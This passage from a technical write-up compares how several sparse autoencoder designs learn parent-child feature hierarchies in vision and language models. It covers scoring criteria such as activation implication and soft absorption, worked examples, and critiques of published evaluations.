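Shuffling an SAE's tree before training, however, would have no effect, because the features don't mean anything yet and all trees of the same shape are equivalent. After training, moving the children of a Tree SAE to new parents would almost certainly damage the reconstruction, even if the original tree were arbitrary, because each child has learned only from examples where its old parent was active.

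A better test would be to train the same SAE design on a transformer with random weights, or on artificial activations that have no hierarchy, such as three colors and three shapes that combine freely. If the SAE still put the shapes under the colors, and scored as high as it does on a real model, the design itself would be producing the hierarchy.

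## Scoring the hierarchies that six autoencoders learn

Each of these designs came with its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements for a concept hierarchy, turned each into a score, and applied the same scores to six kinds of SAE trained on images. None of the scores requires a list of correct parents and children, which nobody has for the features of a large model.

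### Seven requirements

In their example, "tennis" is the parent, and "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are its children. The first requirement is that people can understand each feature by itself. The researchers measure this roughly with a monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that activate the feature strongly. A racket feature scores high if the images that activate it resemble one another.

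Two requirements concern the graph. The first, called hierarchical abstractness, is that a child should be more specific than its parent. A link passes this test if the child has the higher monosemanticity score. For example, photographs of rackets should resemble one another more than photographs of tennis in general do. The second is that siblings should be similar, so rackets and serves should have more in common than two features picked at random.

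The other four requirements concern the strengths of features on individual images. Let $z_p$ be the strength of a parent and $z_c$ that of one of its children. Activation implication means that tennis should be active whenever the racket is:

$$s_{\text{implication}} = P(z_p > 0 \mid z_c > 0).$$

Activation dominance means that when both are active, the evidence for tennis should usually be at least as strong as the evidence for the racket:

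$$s_{\text{dominance}} = P(z_p \ge z_c \mid z_p > 0,\ z_c > 0).$$

Frequent refinement means that an image of tennis should usually activate something more specific as well:

$$s_{\text{refinement}} = P(\text{at least one child is active} \mid z_p > 0).$$

Conditional correlation means that the parent should grow stronger along with its strongest child. The score is a rank correlation $\rho$, between −1 and 1, over the images where at least one child is active:

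$$s_{\text{correlation}} = \rho\big(z_p,\ \max_c z_c\big).$$

Here is an invented table of strengths for five images:

| Image | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player serving | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A rally | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A racket on a bench | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A racket in a shop window | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| An empty tennis court | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The racket feature is active on four images, and the tennis feature is active on three of them, so activation implication is 0.75. Tennis is at least as strong as racket on two of those three, so dominance is 0.67. Tennis is active on four images and has an active child on three of them, so refinement is also 0.75.

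The correlation is much worse, at −1. On the first four images, tennis has strengths of 2, 3, 1 and 0, while its strongest child has strengths of 3, 2, 4 and 5, so the two orders are exactly opposite. The parent is usually active when it should be, but it gets weaker as the evidence for its children gets stronger.

### Drawing the links

The six SAEs are a plain TopK SAE, the matching pursuit SAE, H-SAE, Li and Ren's SAE with separate groups of features, and two Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, like that of Bussmann and colleagues. The other nests the sparsity level, so it has to reconstruct the activation from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144.

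Grandien and colleagues trained each type of SAE on vectors from three models. CLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 from images alone. Both produce one vector per image. Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model that accepts images, produces 280. The images came from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build each graph and another 500,000 to score it. For Gemma, they used 50,000 to build and 70,000 to score. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, and they kept only the 64 strongest features for each vector.

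Only H-SAE assigns parents itself. For the others, the researchers used a rule that Wittenmayer and colleagues had introduced in *CFM* (2026). It measures how much of the child's total activation falls on images where the parent is active:

$$C(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, z_p(x) > 0} z_c(x)}{\sum_x z_c(x)}.$$

The rule draws a link if this share is at least 0.9. In the tennis table, the racket's total is 12, of which 7 falls on images where tennis is active. The share is 0.58, so the rule would not link the racket to tennis, even if that link would make sense.

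The rule selects links for high activation implication, so the surviving links score high on that measure and the other scores are more informative. A parent that absorption has often switched off loses its links before the scoring begins.

The rule also counts a barely active parent as fully active, which can produce false children like those Cao and colleagues found. Keeping only the 64 strongest features should remove some of these cases. The researchers also deleted features with more than about 300 children, since these tend to be always active and have no specific meaning. They dropped top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and removed links from a grandparent to a grandchild if the parent already connected them.

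### Mostly two levels

For CLIP, the graphs looked like this, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features on the third level or below | Variation unexplained, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 11 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 14 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 11 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 11 |
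| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 11 |

The plain TopK SAE, which has no mechanism designed for hierarchies, places about a third of its features in a graph. Its links score better on abstractness and sibling similarity than randomly chosen features and links. An ordinary SAE therefore contains many features that people could sensibly arrange as parents and children. But its parents rarely have an active child, and the strengths of parents and children are inconsistent.

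Nearly all the graphs have only two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, where about a third of the linked features are on the third level or below. It also has the best overall scores for how parents and children activate together. Yet it trains under the loosest limit on active features, since some of its reconstructions can use the whole dictionary. If sparsity brought out the hierarchy, one would expect a looser limit to produce a shallower graph and lower scores.

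Some of that depth may be repetition, though, with many near-copies on the lower levels where a real hierarchy would have finer concepts. About 1,700 of this SAE's features have an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. If two features are each active on 100 images, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share 67 of them. The average overlap with the closest sibling rises from 0.07 on the top level to 0.49 on the second. The features also become clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more specific after that.

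The nested dictionaries did worse. They reduced absorption, but most features in the graph were so broad that parents were no more general than their children.

Matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction but produced no graph. Its encoder subtracts each feature's contribution before choosing the next, so features with similar directions are seldom active together, and a rule based on joint activity produces no links. The choice of rule could therefore explain the missing graph. When the researchers instead linked features by the similarity of their activations, they got a graph of 504 features, but a parent was active only 12 per cent of the time when its child was, and it was the more general of the two in only 3 per cent of links. On Gemma, the original rule found a single parent with its children in two of three runs.

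### An imposed tree without meaning

H-SAE has the tidiest graph, with 361 parents that each have 16 children. Parents and children are active together by design. But the children's monosemanticity scores are close to those of random images, and almost no child counts as more specific than its parent, though half would if the links were random.

This happens because the test confuses incoherent features with general ones. One of H-SAE's parents responds to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activate one of its children have nothing obvious in common. A feature that responds to unrelated images gets a low monosemanticity score, just as a very general concept would, so the parent looks more specific than the child. Grandien and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to the quality of the child features than to the structure of the tree. The same weakness could inflate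 the scores of other SAEs, because a meaningless parent with coherent children would pass the test.

The researchers checked the test on a hierarchy that people had made. They used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose classes come from WordNet, and treated membership of each class as a feature. The more specific class had the higher score in 94 per cent of pairs. The test works when every feature is a real concept, but H-SAE's child features do not meet that condition.

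The comparison is also somewhat unfair to H-SAE. The graphs of the other SAEs leave out most features that don't link well, whereas H-SAE's graph includes all its features. Applying the same rule to H-SAE's features, without using its assigned parents, would show how much of the gap comes from this selection, though selection can't explain why so many children are incoherent. The H-SAE tested here is also far smaller than the one for Gemma 2 2B.

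### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form of absorption in addition to the ordinary, or hard, form. In soft absorption, the parent and child both stay active, but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger.

The poodle example shows how this can arise. Suppose the activation is $p + tc$, where $t$ is how much of the poodle's difference from other dogs is visible. If the poodle feature again points along $c + \delta p$, the dog feature has to supply only the rest:

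$$p + tc = t\,(c + \delta p) + (1 - \delta t)\,p.$$

For $\delta = \tfrac12$ the strengths are:

| Visible difference, $t$ | Poodle feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The dog feature is active every time, so activation implication is perfect, but the correlation is −1. A researcher who checked only whether the dog feature was active would conclude that absorption had not occurred. Ranking the images by the feature's strength to see how much dog each contains would put them in reverse order.

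Dominance is a less reliable sign of soft absorption than correlation because it can occur without any absorption. When $\delta = 0$, the dog feature stays at 1, but the poodle feature is stronger at $t = 1.5$. Grandien and colleagues similarly note that a model may recognize an egg with more confidence than it recognizes that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore require dominance only on average.

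The average correlation was above zero for every SAE with a graph, so parents and children tend to rise together. But every SAE had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduce hard absorption but don't eliminate soft absorption, and neither does H-SAE's strict rule about which features may be active. The researchers suggest that the sparsity constraint may need rethinking, and that a less sparse SAE with consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

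### Angels among the birds

One graph for CLIP from the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity has a "birds" feature above features for various kinds of bird. Roosters, hens and eggs are below "chicken". Angels are also under "birds", probably because they have wings and feathers.

Roosters are a kind of chicken, eggs come from chickens, and angels look like birds in only one respect. All three pairs pass the rule because it only requires the broader feature to be active as well. The "birds" feature may represent wings and feathers, in which case angels belong under it and its name is wrong. Either way, the link shows something about how the SAE represents CLIP's vectors, but it isn't an is-a relation between birds and angels.

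Another graph groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". These have little in common visually, but English uses the same word for two of them, and CLIP learned from captions. This hierarchy reflects the encoder's training and would probably not appear in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Checking DINOv2 for it would be an easy way to separate what comes from pictures from what comes from language.

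Other families are worse. One, automatically labeled "asheville", centers on birds against an open sky and has child features for moons and plants. Another, labeled "moroccan", includes features that respond to placeholder graphics.

The scores aren't a reliable way to distinguish good families from bad ones, because they measure similarity using the embeddings of the encoder under study. If CLIP places billiards near swimming pools, the two will also count as similar in the sibling score. Grandien and colleagues recommend that people inspect the graphs as well. Wittenmayer and colleagues had already assessed theirs with a user study.

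The size of each graph hardly varied between training runs, which Grandien and colleagues take as a sign that the structures are stable. This is weak evidence, because two runs could produce graphs of the same size from different features, as Paulo and Belrose's results for language models suggest. Checking whether the same links appear in each run would settle the question.

### Comparing features with a human taxonomy

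Using a taxonomy made by people avoids relying on an encoder to evaluate itself. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the WordNet categories above them. For each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, they trained a ReLU SAE with 12,288 features on the vector that summarizes the whole image.

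For each feature, they list the classes that activate it and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate the feature:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{classes in the smallest shared category}}.$$

A feature that is active on killer whales and grey whales, the only whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on one kind of shark, the smallest shared category includes hundreds of other animals, and coverage falls to almost 0. Because coverage is so strict, and because a feature for a single class always gets a perfect score, Olson and colleagues also measure height, the average number of steps from the classes up to their smallest shared category.

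The early layers showed almost no hierarchy, because the summary vector still contained little information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven of the 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119. Ninety features at layer 36 completely covered a category of more than one class, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. The paper says in its discussion that early layers align better with the taxonomy, but its results show the opposite.

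Ninety features are less than 1 per cent of the dictionary, but far more than chance would produce. There are 499,500 possible pairs of classes, and in a tree at most 500 of them can make up a whole category. Even if all 12,288 features each responded to two random classes, only about 12 would reach full coverage. Larger categories are even harder to match by chance.

Some features therefore match human categories, but this doesn't show that they encode taxonomic knowledge. Whales look alike, so a feature for their shape could match the category just as well. Olson and colleagues tested features one at a time, so a feature for whales and a feature for killer whales could both match the taxonomy perfectly without ever being active on the same image. They did not look for the same categories in the dense vectors, although linear probes on those vectors also got better at recognizing classes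 in later layers.

### Scores for text

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent for a language model, using layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Their own design, AG-SAE, lets a feature have zero, one or several parents. It accepts a set of parents only if they are usually all active when the child is, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child still adds something to the reconstruction.

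They scored each link on whether it still predicts activations on new text, whether the child adds anything beyond its parents, and whether a language model judged that the relation made sense. The language model did not know which SAE the link came from.

| SAE | Single-parent links that make sense, per cent | All links that pass all three checks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77 | 70 |
| Flat SAE, links drawn afterwards | 69 | 41 |
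| Feature forest | 57 | 51 |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 30 | 25 |
| Matryoshka SAE, one parent | 24 | 22 |
| Tree SAE | 23 | 19 |

AG-SAE leads, but the first two checks closely resemble the criteria it uses to choose its links. On the judgment of meaning, which was not used in training, it leads the flat SAE by only eight points.

The flat SAE's second place in that column is more surprising. It beat Luo and colleagues' feature forest on meaning, whereas in their own tests the forest had beaten links drawn between separately trained SAEs. The results probably differ because Luo and colleagues linked each baseline feature to the most similar one in the next smaller dictionary, while Shen and colleagues gave the flat SAE the same search over sets of parents that AG-SAE uses. The linking rule may therefore matter as much as the training.

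That also makes the low Matryoshka scores hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues linked those features with a scaled measure of how similarly they activate. When Cao and colleagues tried four versions of such a measure on their own SAEs, a scaled one consistently produced the fewest good pairs.

Of AG-SAE's 30,720 features, 65 per cent have neither parents nor children. Grandien and colleagues could link a share close to the remaining 35 per cent in a plain SAE on CLIP, although the rules and models differ. In both cases, most features belong to no hierarchy that these methods can find.

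About a quarter of the AG-SAE features that have parents have more than one. A feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which respond to appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal", and to the parties in a case. All three parents are active at 442 of the 484 places where the appellant feature is active. The appellant feature is active at 442 of the 448 places where all three parents are active, but at no more than 38 per cent of the places where any given parent is active.

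This child behaves like an overlap of its parents, much like "blue square". Allowing several parents means it doesn't have to be placed under just one, but this doesn't address Leask and colleagues' objection that the SAE may have created the combination.

Shen and colleagues also used artificial data with 24 known features. A flat SAE found all 24 and reconstructed the data perfectly, but it doesn't link them to each other. AG-SAE recovered all the features and relations. The feature forest found 23 features but only two of the eight single-parent relations, which shows that a model can learn features well and still miss most of the links between them.

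Zhang and colleagues ran a control with shuffled families for text too. They took families of nouns from WordNet and measured whether the directions in SAEs for Pythia-160M matched the family as a whole better than its members. The differences between families followed the order their calculation predicts, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on held-out families. None of 500 shufflings, which swapped in children from other families, gave so strong a result. They had first planned a different test, which turned out to depend mainly on family size, and they chose a separate measure for each layer, so the held-out families provide most of the evidence. The result ties the SAE's directions to real word families, but it doesn't test links between features.

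Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for a diffusion model. CLIP and DINOv2 encode images but don't generate them, and although Gemma 4 generates text, the SAEs here take only its image vectors as input. The scores would also need changes before they could be used to test Kong and colleagues' graphs. Strengths from SAEs at different timesteps aren't on a common scale, so dominance would mean little, and whole-image similarity is a poor way to compare a face with an eye. Activation implication would be easier to adapt, since it would mean checking how much of an eye feature's heatmap lies inside the linked face feature's heatmap.
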